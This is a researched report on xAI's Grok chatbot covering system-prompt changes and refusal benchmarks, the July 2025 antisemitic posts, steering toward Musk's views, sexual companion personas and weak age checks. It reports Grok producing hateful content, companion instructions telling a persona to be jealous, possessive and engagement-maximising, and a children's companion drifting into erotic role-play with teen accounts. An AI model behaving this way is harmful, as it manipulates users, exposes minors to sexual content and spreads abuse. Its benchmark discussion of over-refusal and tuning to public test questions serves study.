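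After SpeechMap published this result, someone from xAI asked for a retest. To reduce refusals, xAI had since changed the "injected" system prompt, which is the text it inserts ahead of a user's request. SpeechMap retested both versions of the model, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

| Version of Grok 4 Fast | Full compliance before | Full compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 77.5% | 94.1% |
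| Without reasoning | 77.9% | 97.9% |

The edit cut failures to comply by about three quarters in the reasoning version and nine tenths in the non-reasoning version. For roughly one request in five, whether the user got full help depended on the system prompt.

SpeechMap's evidence is cleaner than that from the other three cases because it includes scores from before and after the change. In the other cases, outsiders had only scattered replies to judge by, and in May and July they had to infer the cause from strange answers. However, SpeechMap relied on xAI's word that only the prompt had changed, and an unannounced update to the model could have produced some of the gain.

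SpeechMap's account doesn't include the old or new wording, either, so we can't tell from the scores whether xAI removed an instruction that had been causing refusals or added one that overrode the model's training to be cautious. The first explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, because xAI kept Grok 4's basic refusal policy in the prompt, and a badly worded version could easily have made the model refuse lawful requests.

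xAI treated the low score as a fault and fixed it, with no outcry to force its hand. SpeechMap called this the project's "first major success". For users who want help with lawful but contentious writing, it was one.

### Whether permissiveness caused the hostile posts

Musk's first explanation in July was that Grok was too permissive and gave users the vile content they asked for. That fits the reply about Hitler, which answered a leading question. xAI's later account partly supports him, since the company faulted Grok for following the thread "as opposed to responding responsibly or refusing to respond to unsavory requests". A stricter chatbot would probably have declined at least some of those requests.

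But Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted. Refusing less can't explain those, because there was no request to refuse. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed also don't concern what Grok may say. They were instructions to mirror people's tone and to be engaging, which a developer could also give to a chatbot with strict content rules. Only the line about offending people is permissive in any ordinary sense, and even that goes beyond allowing offensive answers when the evidence supports them, because it presents Grok as the sort of character who enjoys giving offence.

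The May replies are an easier case because someone had instructed Grok to talk about something else. How strict its refusal policy was made no difference, since no chatbot would refuse to look up a pitcher's salary.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* argues that the July posts grew out of Musk's efforts to build his own political views into Grok, and cites his wish to train it on "politically incorrect facts". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that both Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a part.

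The dates give these critics some support. Ha (2025), in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, reported hostile posts on 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed, so that update can't be the only cause. It may well explain why the posts became so extreme on 8 July, and only xAI's account offers a specific mechanism. But xAI also called the added instructions "deprecated", meaning that it had retired them, so somebody at the company had written them earlier, presumably because they wanted a chatbot that talked like that.

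Grok's permissiveness seems to have made the July failure worse. A model that refuses more readily can still refuse to produce harmful content when its instructions go wrong, but xAI had chosen to make Grok refuse less. The retest suggests that a developer can still loosen refusals substantially without telling a chatbot to imitate the people around it. It doesn't show that this is safe, because SpeechMap scores how a model responds to requests and wouldn't detect unprompted abuse.

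### Steering towards Musk's views

An owner can steer a permissive chatbot as easily as a strict one. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes how a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his own preoccupations. Grok was equally willing to answer before and after the change, which affected only the opinion it gave.

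The New York Times tested whether prompts caused such shifts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. This is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing old screenshots, and it ties the rightward shift described earlier to the prompts. However, some answers moved left, which shows that xAI's control was far from complete.

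Grok 4 leaned towards Musk's views even without an instruction to do so. Soon after its release in July 2025, users saw it searching for his opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. It didn't do this when asked for the best type of mango. Its published prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a contentious topic, but nothing about Musk's views.

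xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned its way there. Asked "What do you think?", it concluded that an AI has no opinions of its own, remembered that xAI had made it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. A similar search explained another odd result. Grok had no surname, so when people asked for one it looked online and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke about itself.

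xAI responded by editing the prompt again, this time to require answers based on Grok's "independent analysis". It also said that it intended to correct the habit of searching for Musk's views in the model itself. Outsiders could read the new line on GitHub within days, but The Decoder pointed out that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or the methods it used to shape the model's behaviour, so they had no comparable way to check the deeper repair.

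## How often Grok refuses compared with other models

When xAI launched Grok, it claimed that Grok answers questions most other AI systems reject. Four projects tested this in 2025 and 2026 by sending the same requests to Grok and competing models and counting the refusals. Each project used a different kind of request.

Grok was among the most permissive models in all four, but other models were usually about as permissive. Hardly any model refused any of the mildest requests.

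### Requests to write contentious speech

SpeechMap, the volunteer project behind the retest of Grok 4 Fast, is the largest of the four. According to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*, a developer working alone under the alias xlr8harder launched it. The project asks models to write things many people would object to, such as satire, criticism of a government or a case for an unpopular moral view. To comply, a model must write the requested piece rather than only explain the controversy.

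A second model, the judge, then grades each response as "complete" if the tested model did what the user asked, "evasive" if it dodged the request, or "denial" if it declined. A model's score is its percentage of complete responses, so a watered-down essay lowers the score just as an open refusal does. By 2026 the project had about 569,000 responses from 269 models, or roughly 2,100 per model.

On this test, Grok 3 completed 96.2% of requests in April 2025, when the average across models was 71.3%. Grok 4 later completed 98%. In the 2026 data, models completed about 64% of requests overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 29% and 41%, depending on the judge and on whether Claude reasoned before answering.

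Grok 4 and Mistral 3 Large effectively tied, scoring 98.0% and 98.1%. The difference is about two requests out of 2,100, much smaller than the shift of about a full point in the typical model's score after a later change of judge.

SpeechMap also ranks developers, using a six-month moving average that gives the most weight to their latest models. When the project introduced this ranking, xAI was first of 19 developers, Mistral second, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. In 2026 Mistral took first place. SpeechMap said that Mistral had released models with minimal censorship from the start but had publicized it less.

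xAI lost the lead because of Grok 4.20, which scored 98.2% with reasoning switched on and 62.6% with it off. Without reasoning, then, a new Grok model was slightly less compliant than the pooled figure for all models. SpeechMap says it isn't unusual for the two modes to score quite differently, but 36 points is a very large gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was under 7.

SpeechMap offers two possible explanations. Training a model to reason can accidentally change its other behaviour, or xAI may have worked on Grok's willingness to answer only in reasoning mode. The second explanation fits xAI's statement that it trained Grok 4.20 partly on worked examples that reason through the refusal policy. A model that has learned to accept borderline requests by reasoning about them might be more cautious when it has to answer immediately, though this is a guess. Either way, Grok's refusal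 rate depends on the version and on whether reasoning is turned on, a setting that many users never think about.

### A Grok model as the judge

xAI cared enough about these scores to ask for the Grok 4 Fast retest. SpeechMap has since replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, so a Grok model now grades Grok and all its competitors.

The project relies on donations, and it made the switch to cut the cost of grading a model from $9.91 to $0.66. But a judge from xAI might grade xAI's models too favorably or its rivals' models too harshly.

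On a sample of 400 responses, most of the candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o a little less than 80% of the time. SpeechMap had drawn that sample evenly from its grading categories, which gave it an unusually large share of responses that are hard to grade, such as those in which a model says it won't help and then does exactly what the user wanted. But when Grok regraded the full collection, about 5% of the grades changed, and the overall share of complete responses fell from 63.8% to 63.6%.

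There is little sign that the new judge favours its own family. None of the ten models that gained most was a Grok model, and Mistral kept its lead over xAI. Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, more than twice the drop of any other developer that SpeechMap lists. This slightly widened the measured gap between Grok and Claude, but Anthropic was near the bottom under the old judge too.

A more basic weakness is that all the questions are public. This lets anyone check the grading, but it also lets any developer tune a model or a prompt to the test, and a high score means less when the developer is working towards it. There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok on these questions, but the retest shows that someone at xAI was watching the scores and could raise them quickly.

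### Arguments and Facebook posts

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues reviewed developers' written rules and found xAI's to be the least restrictive. They also tested the models' behavior by sending the same 64 prompts to one model from each of eight developers between 26 August and 10 September 2025. All the prompts were lawful and concerned current disputes, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's professional tournaments, whether the United States owes reparations for racism, and who is responsible for the war in Ukraine.

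Twenty-four of the prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and the other 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The team marked each response as an acceptance or a refusal. A response that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that fulfilled it and added counterarguments did not. The table gives the share of prompts that each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
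|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Every American and French model supplied all 24 sets of arguments. Only the two Chinese models refused any, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

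Grok's whole lead over its Western rivals therefore comes from the Facebook posts. Grok wrote three more than Llama 4 or Mistral and 17 more than Claude. The team sent each prompt only once, and a model can accept a request on one attempt and refuse it on the next. The gap of three could easily be luck, but the gap of 17 is a real difference.

Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, found a similar divide in soft moderation by GPT and DeepSeek. Both models mostly took the requested side in direct answers but switched sides more often in social media posts. Even when the user wanted a post arguing "yes", GPT argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

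Greene and Shapiro's results don't cover Grok, so they don't show how often it switches sides. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recorded no refusals for Grok, and they would have counted a switch as a refusal. But their sample was small, in English and limited to single exchanges, so it can't show whether Grok becomes stricter as a conversation goes on.

Grok 4 came first in the same research's overall ranking with 65.2%, a figure that is easy to confuse with these acceptance rates. This is the share of 66 available points that Grok earned on a 27-question assessment of each developer's "free-speech culture". The prompts were worth 16 of those points, and the rest covered areas such as published rules, disclosure about training and support for different languages.

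The two rankings are quite different. Mistral tied for second place on the prompts but came sixth overall with 45.8%, while GPT-5 refused a fifth of the prompts and came second overall. The Future of Free Speech confused the two in its press release, which described the overall ranking as a ranking of "openness to contested sociopolitical issues". Anyone who read only the press release would think ChatGPT was more willing than Mistral to write about controversial subjects, although ChatGPT refused more of the prompts.

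### Criticism of governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether the willingness of ten models from six developers to criticise people in power depends on the country. Grok 4 Fast was the only xAI model tested. Five of the places chosen actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

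For each place, the researchers picked four targets: an office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They made seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two were for text that justified or made light of violence against the target.

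This produced 13,524 usable responses. Automated classifiers sorted them into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none, out of as many as 400 requests. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gave Claude as an example of this gap, since it would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. That model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones.

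Grok's low refusal rate was more unusual for restrictive countries than for permissive ones. For the permissive countries, Llama 4 Maverick also refused nothing, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models refused 7% or less. For the restrictive countries, Llama's rate rose to 30%, and almost no other model refused as rarely as Grok.

Gemini 3 Flash may have been the only other model that, like Grok, never refused a request. The Oversight Board writes that Gemini never refused, but a table in the same study shows it refusing 25% of requests about Taiwan. The Board seems to have swapped the Gemini and DeepSeek figures in either the text or the table. Grok's refusal rate is zero in both, so the discrepancy affects only which rival matched it.

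Grok declined 73% of requests that involved violence, while six of the other models declined more than 97%. It gave a justification for violence 18% of the time, compared with 46% for Gemini 3 Flash, but wrote the violent limerick 35% of the time, more than any other model.

Grok refused 89% of violent requests about the restrictive places and 61% of those about the permissive ones, and no other model had a meaningful gap of this kind. So Grok also shows the tendency that the Oversight Board found elsewhere, to be more careful about repressive governments. Grok refused no requests for flyers or limericks, so the tendency could not appear there.

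The Oversight Board found that Grok almost never refused to give an opinion. It counted 59 or 60 clear answers out of a possible 60 for each of Chile, China, Taiwan and Turkey, but only 31 for the United States. Failed connections might account for a few of the 29 missing answers about the United States, but they were too rare to explain them all. Grok 4 Fast apparently avoided giving clear opinions about American politics much more often than about politics in the other four places.

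The Oversight Board wanted to test the underlying models rather than the chatbots built on them, so it accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off those companies' additional filters, and used a system prompt that told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The Grok 4 Fast retest showed how much a prompt can change that model's refusals, so people who use Grok in its own app or on X may get different results.

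### Questions about challenged books

The other tests asked models to take sides. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) looked at more ordinary questions, about books that somebody has tried to remove from an American school or library.

The researchers chose 200 challenged books from the American Library Association's records, including *Gender Queer*, *Lolita* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and 200 comparable books with no recorded challenge. They asked six models 17 questions about each book. Some were simple, such as a request for a plot summary. Others were framed as coming from a worried parent or a teacher planning a lesson, and one asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes.

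The models refused 30 times in 40,800 tests, or 0.07% of the time. Twenty-seven of the refusals were about the challenged books. Grok 4.1 Fast's only refusal was about an unchallenged book. GPT-4o also refused once, and DeepSeek refused most often, declining ten of 6,800 questions.

Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusal to warning, but their data can't show a shift because they collected all the responses in February 2026 and had no earlier figures for comparison. The low rate isn't very surprising, since these are well-known books that shops sell and most libraries can lend, and the study didn't ask the models to write new sex scenes for them.

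Yu and colleagues searched the responses for cautionary phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit". Grok, which xAI markets as less censored, used them in 51.9% of its answers about challenged books, the highest rate of the six chatbots. Claude had the lowest rate, at 37.7%. Grok also had the highest rate for unchallenged books, at 39.1%.

This may not mean that Grok was more cautious, because a keyword search can't distinguish a warning from a blunt description. A model that calls a scene "explicit" may just be answering the question. Grok was also the least likely to hedge about challenged books with phrases like "it depends". It appears to have told readers plainly what was in a book and let them decide, which is roughly what xAI promised.

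### Why advocacy separates the models

Explaining why parents object to *Gender Queer* takes much the same knowledge as writing a Facebook post that demands its removal. But the explanation informs the person who asked for it, while the post is finished persuasion that the user can publish under their own name or many false ones. A developer that worries about propaganda, or about looking partisan, therefore has a reason to refuse the post and almost no reason to refuse the explanation.

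When asked for protest material, most models refused flyers more often than limericks about the same targets, although a limerick can be just as rude. Some of GPT-5 mini's refusals cited "persuasive political messaging" as the problem. The Oversight Board rightly warns that a model's stated reason doesn't reliably explain why it refused, but the higher refusal rate for flyers also suggests that political persuasion was a factor.

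xAI's 2025 threshold for refusal, clear intent to commit a serious crime, gave Grok much less reason to refuse advocacy. A post against reparations doesn't come close to that, and nor does a flyer criticising the king of Thailand for a protest in Brisbane. Violent material comes closer, and there Grok did refuse most of the time.

Meta's and Mistral's models wrote 37 of the 40 Facebook posts despite their developers' bans on hate speech and disinformation, so written rules can't fully explain the differences in refusal rates. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently made different training choices, or at least got a different result.

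xAI's launch claim looks exaggerated in this light, at least for 2025 and 2026. All five of Grok 4's Western rivals supplied every argument that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked for, and four of its seven rivals wrote at least 80% of the posts. Most other AI systems don't reject most questions of this kind. The claim is fairer as a comparison with ChatGPT and Claude, since GPT-5 refused about a third of the posts and Claude Sonnet 4 more than two fifths.

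### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal rates from different tests can't be compared. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73% of the 64 prompts from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed less than half of SpeechMap's. Anthropic may have made the newer model stricter, but the tests also use different requests, and SpeechMap doesn't count partial answers as completed. A 27% refusal rate on 64 prompts also doesn't show how often Claude refuses controversial questions in general.

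The rate also doesn't measure accuracy. SpeechMap's judge checks whether a response does what the user asked, so an essay full of invented statistics can be rated "complete", just as a careful one can. Measuring quality requires a different design, such as the one in *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, in which evaluators asked eight chatbots, including Grok, short neutral questions and scored the answers.

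Refusal rates don't measure whether a model's answers are well founded, which matters for Grok's political opinions. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers about Taiwan's leaders and institutions 49% of the time and about Chile's 2% of the time, although both places are free democracies. It answered "Yes" when asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest against Taiwan's president. The Oversight Board suggests that some models may default to an unfavourable answer. If Grok does, it is giving users confident verdicts with very little basis.

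It is even harder to infer harm from these numbers. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues excluded illegal requests, so Grok's 100% is no evidence about how it handles fraud or weapons, and it is compatible with xAI's report that Grok 4 refused almost all plainly criminal requests. The Oversight Board's requests about violence come closest to testing for harm, but even a cartoonish limerick about hitting a president counted as compliance.

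The harm also depends on who sees the answer. The Oversight Board, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all sent their requests through programming interfaces (APIs), and only the researchers read the answers. When Grok complies with a request in a public thread on X, anyone in the thread can see the result, including the person it is about.

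## Companions and explicit chat modes

The refusal tests mostly concerned politics, and none measured sexual conversation. xAI began selling sexual conversation in 2025, first through a set of voices and then through animated characters. Neither is on by default, so the most important question is who can turn them on.

### The voice modes

xAI released a voice mode for Grok 3 on Sunday 23 February 2025, six days after the model itself, and limited it to paying subscribers. ChatGPT already had something similar. The difference, according to Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative*, was that Grok offered several uncensored personalities, which all used the same female voice.

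By default, Grok's "unhinged" mode cursed at users and belittled them non-stop, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. When the AI researcher Riley Goodside repeatedly interrupted it and told it to yell louder, it screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up. "Sexy" mode, which xAI marked "18+", behaved much like a phone sex operator, while "Romantic" mode stammered and sounded insecure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* also lists tamer options, such as a storyteller and a professor, along with an "Unlicensed Therapist". Users could also create their own characters.

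xAI stood further apart from its biggest rivals here than it did on politics. heise online's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* noted that other companies suppress swearing and moaning in their voice modes as much as possible. In September 2025, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) drew the same contrast with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which blocked sexual requests.

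### Ani and Rudi

xAI introduced Companions, chatbot personas with animated 3D bodies built for ongoing conversation, in mid-July 2025, about a week after it switched off Grok's antisemitic replies on X. The first two were Ani, a blonde anime-style woman in a black dress and lace choker, and Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda.

Users turned the characters on in the app's settings. DESIblitz reported that Musk called this a "soft launch" and said xAI would make turning them on easier within days. xAI intended the feature for paying SuperGrok subscribers, but some free users also had access.

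A companion starts with persona instructions, which tell the model what character to play. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the text of these instructions. One version that circulated online, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes a 22-year-old with a small-town childhood, a dog called Dominus and a dislike of small talk.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes other instructions for Ani from Grok.com source code that the newspaper obtained and verified. Ani was to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from the user, to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to be "always a little horny". According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, the instructions also called for Ani to undress and to "be explicit and initiate".

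The second part is an affection score. What the user says affects whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, and a high enough score unlocks more content. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* gives the range as -10 to +15 across five levels, with exclusive responses and animations at the highest. CyberLink is a software vendor with no inside knowledge of Grok, so those numbers may be out of date or wrong. A user quoted by DESIblitz also said that Ani's adult mode, in which the character appears in lingerie, only became available at a certain relationship level.

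The companion's animated body reflects the score through gestures and facial expressions, so flirting produces a visible reaction as well as a verbal one. Charging by subscription gives xAI a reason to keep users coming back.

Much of this has little to do with permissiveness, since a developer could let adults have sexual conversations with a chatbot without telling it to be jealous. The instructions for xAI's other companions were also designed to hold users' attention. They included leaving users "breathless and wanting more right now" and adding a question or a story if the conversation stalled. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was championing a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Ani's jealousy makes more sense as a way to increase that time than as a way to respect what users want.

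### Early doubts about the age barrier

xAI's main barrier between children and Ani's adult mode was a question about age. CyberLink's guide says that users had to confirm their age before choosing a character. Grok itself told Euronews (2025) that children couldn't get the adult version because it "requires explicit user commands to unlock" and an age check. That is only Grok's own account, so it is weak evidence.

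The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography, reported that with "minimal testing" by one employee, Ani described itself as a child and talked about sexual arousal before the employee had turned on the explicit mode. This was one person's trial, and NCOSE opposes such products on principle. If its account is accurate, the unlocking system didn't reliably hold back sexual content, and the persona's stated age of 22 didn't stop the model from playing someone younger.

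### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran the most detailed outside test from November 2025 to 22 January 2026 and reported it in *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried Grok in the iPhone app, on its website and through its account on X. They used free and paid plans, and tried text, voice, images, video and companions with Kids Mode, the child-safety setting, on and off. In the app, they gave a teenager's true age for some accounts and a false age for others.

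What a teenager could reach depended on where they signed in and whether they told the truth.

| How the teenager signed in | What Grok offered |
|---|---|
| Website | All features, including the adult companions and the "Sexy" and "Romantic" modes, with no question about age; image generation for subscribers |
| App, giving a true age under 18 | Ordinary chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, Good Rudi; image generation for subscribers |
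| App, giving a false adult birth date | The full adult product |

Grok missed other signs of age and kept giving testers access after they mentioned classes, parents or being underage. It occasionally asked whether a user was 18, but accepted a yes.

Good Rudi is the version of the red panda that xAI offers to children. In long conversations, it began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and engage in erotic role-play, even with Kids Mode on. Common Sense Media attributes this to safety boundaries breaking down over time. Chatbots commonly have this weakness, since a long conversation gives the model a lot of recent text to follow besides its original instructions. But Good Rudi's switch to the adult companions' voices suggests that xAI hadn't properly separated the child's companion from the adult ones.

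The adult companions behaved much as their instructions suggested they would. They were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends and claimed to think about the user between conversations. The app sent notifications inviting people back, sometimes to a sexual scenario. Users could unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak" of regular use.

When testers posing as teenagers shared worrying feelings, companions tended to offer more companionship instead of suggesting a parent or a counsellor. One replied, "We'll find the colors together." Grok's ordinary chat also did badly. When a tester described hearing voices, it told a story about government surveillance through "smart drywall".

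Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and gave it the same rating on seven of the nonprofit's eight principles. It rated the other, use of data, "High Risk". It credited Grok with keeping track of long conversations but said that parents shouldn't let teenagers use it.

The assessment relies on examples, so it is much better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. Testers looking for failures will find more of them than an ordinary teenager would, although these testers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know. The finding about the website doesn't depend on how persistent the testers were, because the site never asked for an age.

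### The workers who reviewed the conversations

xAI employs people to label and transcribe what Grok produces, so that it can train later versions. In September 2025, Business Insider (2025) reported on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated sexual abuse of children. Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, quotes one who felt sick at how many people were "looking for that kind of thing". Another had quit over the amount of upsetting material.

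Some of this came through an internal programme, Project Rabbit. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI faced internal controversy over 'Project Rabbit'* describes it as training for Grok's voice and avatars that exposed staff to explicit material. xAI paused the project in spring 2025, later resumed it and ended it in August. Workers said the work felt like eavesdropping, because users "clearly didn't understand" that other people might be listening.

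The Washington Post obtained a waiver that xAI had sent its human data team in spring 2025, asking them to accept work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post reports that xAI had originally advised staff to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but that guidance had changed by that summer. One employee who worked on audio said the team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

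That detail matters because a habit that Grok learned in training is harder to undo than a missing filter.

Interviews can't show how often Grok produced illegal material or refused to, and the workers who talk to reporters may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Still, two newsrooms heard similar accounts, and one of them had the waiver.

### Why allowing some sexual content complicates the rest

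Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" will face "more gray areas". Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, said that a company that allows explicit output has to take "really strong measures" to keep children out of it.

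If a developer bans all sexual content, its filter only has to recognise sex, but if the developer allows it for adults, the filter also has to judge how old a character is, and a fictional character has no birth date to check. A user can establish that a character is 22 and then, over several messages, describe someone much younger. Matching images against a database of known abuse images doesn't help, because a newly generated image won't be in the database.

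A complete ban on erotica doesn't prevent AI-generated abuse material, which OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported to NCMEC. A filter enforcing the ban must also tell erotica apart from medical advice and sex education, and it will block some lawful fiction by mistake.

The argument means that a developer who allows sexual content needs more safety work than one who doesn't, though it doesn't prove that developers should never allow it. xAI seems to have done less. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, when OpenAI had dozens on similar teams. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *머스크의 AI '그록' 트래픽 절반 이상이 성인 콘텐츠…엔지니어 이탈도* puts the number at about six by the end of the year. In June 2026, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that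 there were no "quick fixes" for separating illegal content from the rest.

Critics also point out that xAI filed no reports with NCMEC for 2024. The figure doesn't cover the voice modes or the companions, which didn't exist yet. But Grok could already generate images by then, so the lack of reports may mean that xAI wasn't looking very hard.

### Adult choice and the missing age check

There is a reasonable case for these products. Adults in most countries can legally read erotica and watch pornography. A sexual conversation with a fictional adult involves no performer a producer could exploit and depicts no real person who might object. If xAI refused to provide such conversations, many customers would look elsewhere, perhaps to services with fewer safeguards.

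Some users want uncensored content. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the article's title, *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored*, comes from one of them. People who file complaints aren't typical users, but some cared enough about censorship to complain to a regulator.

All of this assumes that the user is an adult, and xAI did little to check. Its defenders could reply that anyone can lie about a birth date, and that stricter checks would require identity documents or face scans, which many adults don't want to hand over for this purpose. That is a fair defence of the app, but it doesn't excuse the website, where xAI didn't ask users their age, or Good Rudi, which moved into sexual role-play with accounts that had truthfully given a child's age.

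xAI also had time to fix the children's companion. In April 2026, almost three months after Common Sense Media published its findings, NCOSE (2026) said its own research had found that Good Rudi could have sexually explicit conversations, and called on xAI to stop offering it to children.

The companions' design weakens the argument from choice even for adults. Someone who pays for a sexual conversation has chosen that content, but hasn't obviously chosen a character with hidden instructions to act jealous and keep them talking. It is unclear how much harm this does. Common Sense Media recorded what the companions wrote but did not measure whether real users became dependent on them. Musk himself has predicted that AI will "one-shot the human limbic system", the part of the brain involved in emotion.

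### Usage, money and the present state

In June 2026, The Information reported that two recent xAI employees put adult content at "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business reported that even xAI's coding model received many requests for pornography, apparently because it cost less than the general model.

This estimate comes from two unnamed people and combines pornographic images and videos with role-play chats, so it can't show how much of the traffic goes to Ani and the other companions. SpaceX's stock market filing didn't disclose the adult share, but it did give overall totals, which The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now* reports as 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026.

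Revenue is just as hard to separate out. Grok had 117 million users in that quarter, and SpaceX's AI division took in $3.2 billion in 2025, but that revenue includes advertising on X. Dagens PS's *Uppgifter om Musks X AI* gives both numbers and adds that the company has reportedly set aside $530 million for possible legal costs connected with content and use.

VKTR links Grok's largely male audience to its anime companion, Ani. It cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that 82% of Grok's weekly users over six months were male, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. The inference is weak, because 77.8% of Claude's users were also male and Anthropic sells no similar companion.

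Segye Ilbo reports that some engineers left xAI after the company assigned them to work on the companion Ani. xAI has mostly not answered the criticism in public, and neither it nor Musk responded to the Washington Post's detailed questions. But SpaceX warned investors that Grok could generate explicit and exploitative material.

In June 2026 xAI was still expanding its adult image and video generation, a market that The Decoder says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will not enter, although OpenAI had announced plans for adult text. xAI's terms require an age check for access to adult material only in Australia.

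## Images of real people, from politicians to sexualised edits

Grok produced only text until August 2024. Over the next 16 months, xAI released four image tools, and each one let users do more with real people's likenesses. Critics first worried about fake pictures of politicians. By the end of 2025, users were asking Grok to edit strangers' own photographs to undress them, and Grok was posting the results publicly.

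### Politicians on demand

xAI released its first image generator less than three months before the American presidential election of 2024. It had no image model of its own yet, so it used Flux, from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. Users typed a description and got a picture, which they could then post on X.

The generator accepted prompts that named politicians. An American radio reporter who tried it got pictures of people stuffing and smashing ballot boxes, and others in which Kamala Harris and Donald Trump appeared to hold guns or sit in jail. Harris didn't always look like herself, and a request for the current president, then Joe Biden, produced someone who looked like Trump.

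Rival tools made misleading election pictures too. Earlier that year, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, wrote 40 prompts about the election and tried each on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. In *Fake Image Factories*, they judged that 41% of the 160 tests produced election disinformation.

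In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) used a broader set of prompts to test how image services handle ordinary political requests, which a small set on one theme can't show. They collected news headlines about eight American politicians, from both reliable and unreliable outlets, and had GPT-4o turn each headline into a description of a photograph. Adding a reworded copy of each description gave them 400 prompts. They sent all 400 to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI and the smaller StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November 2024. They didn't test Grok.

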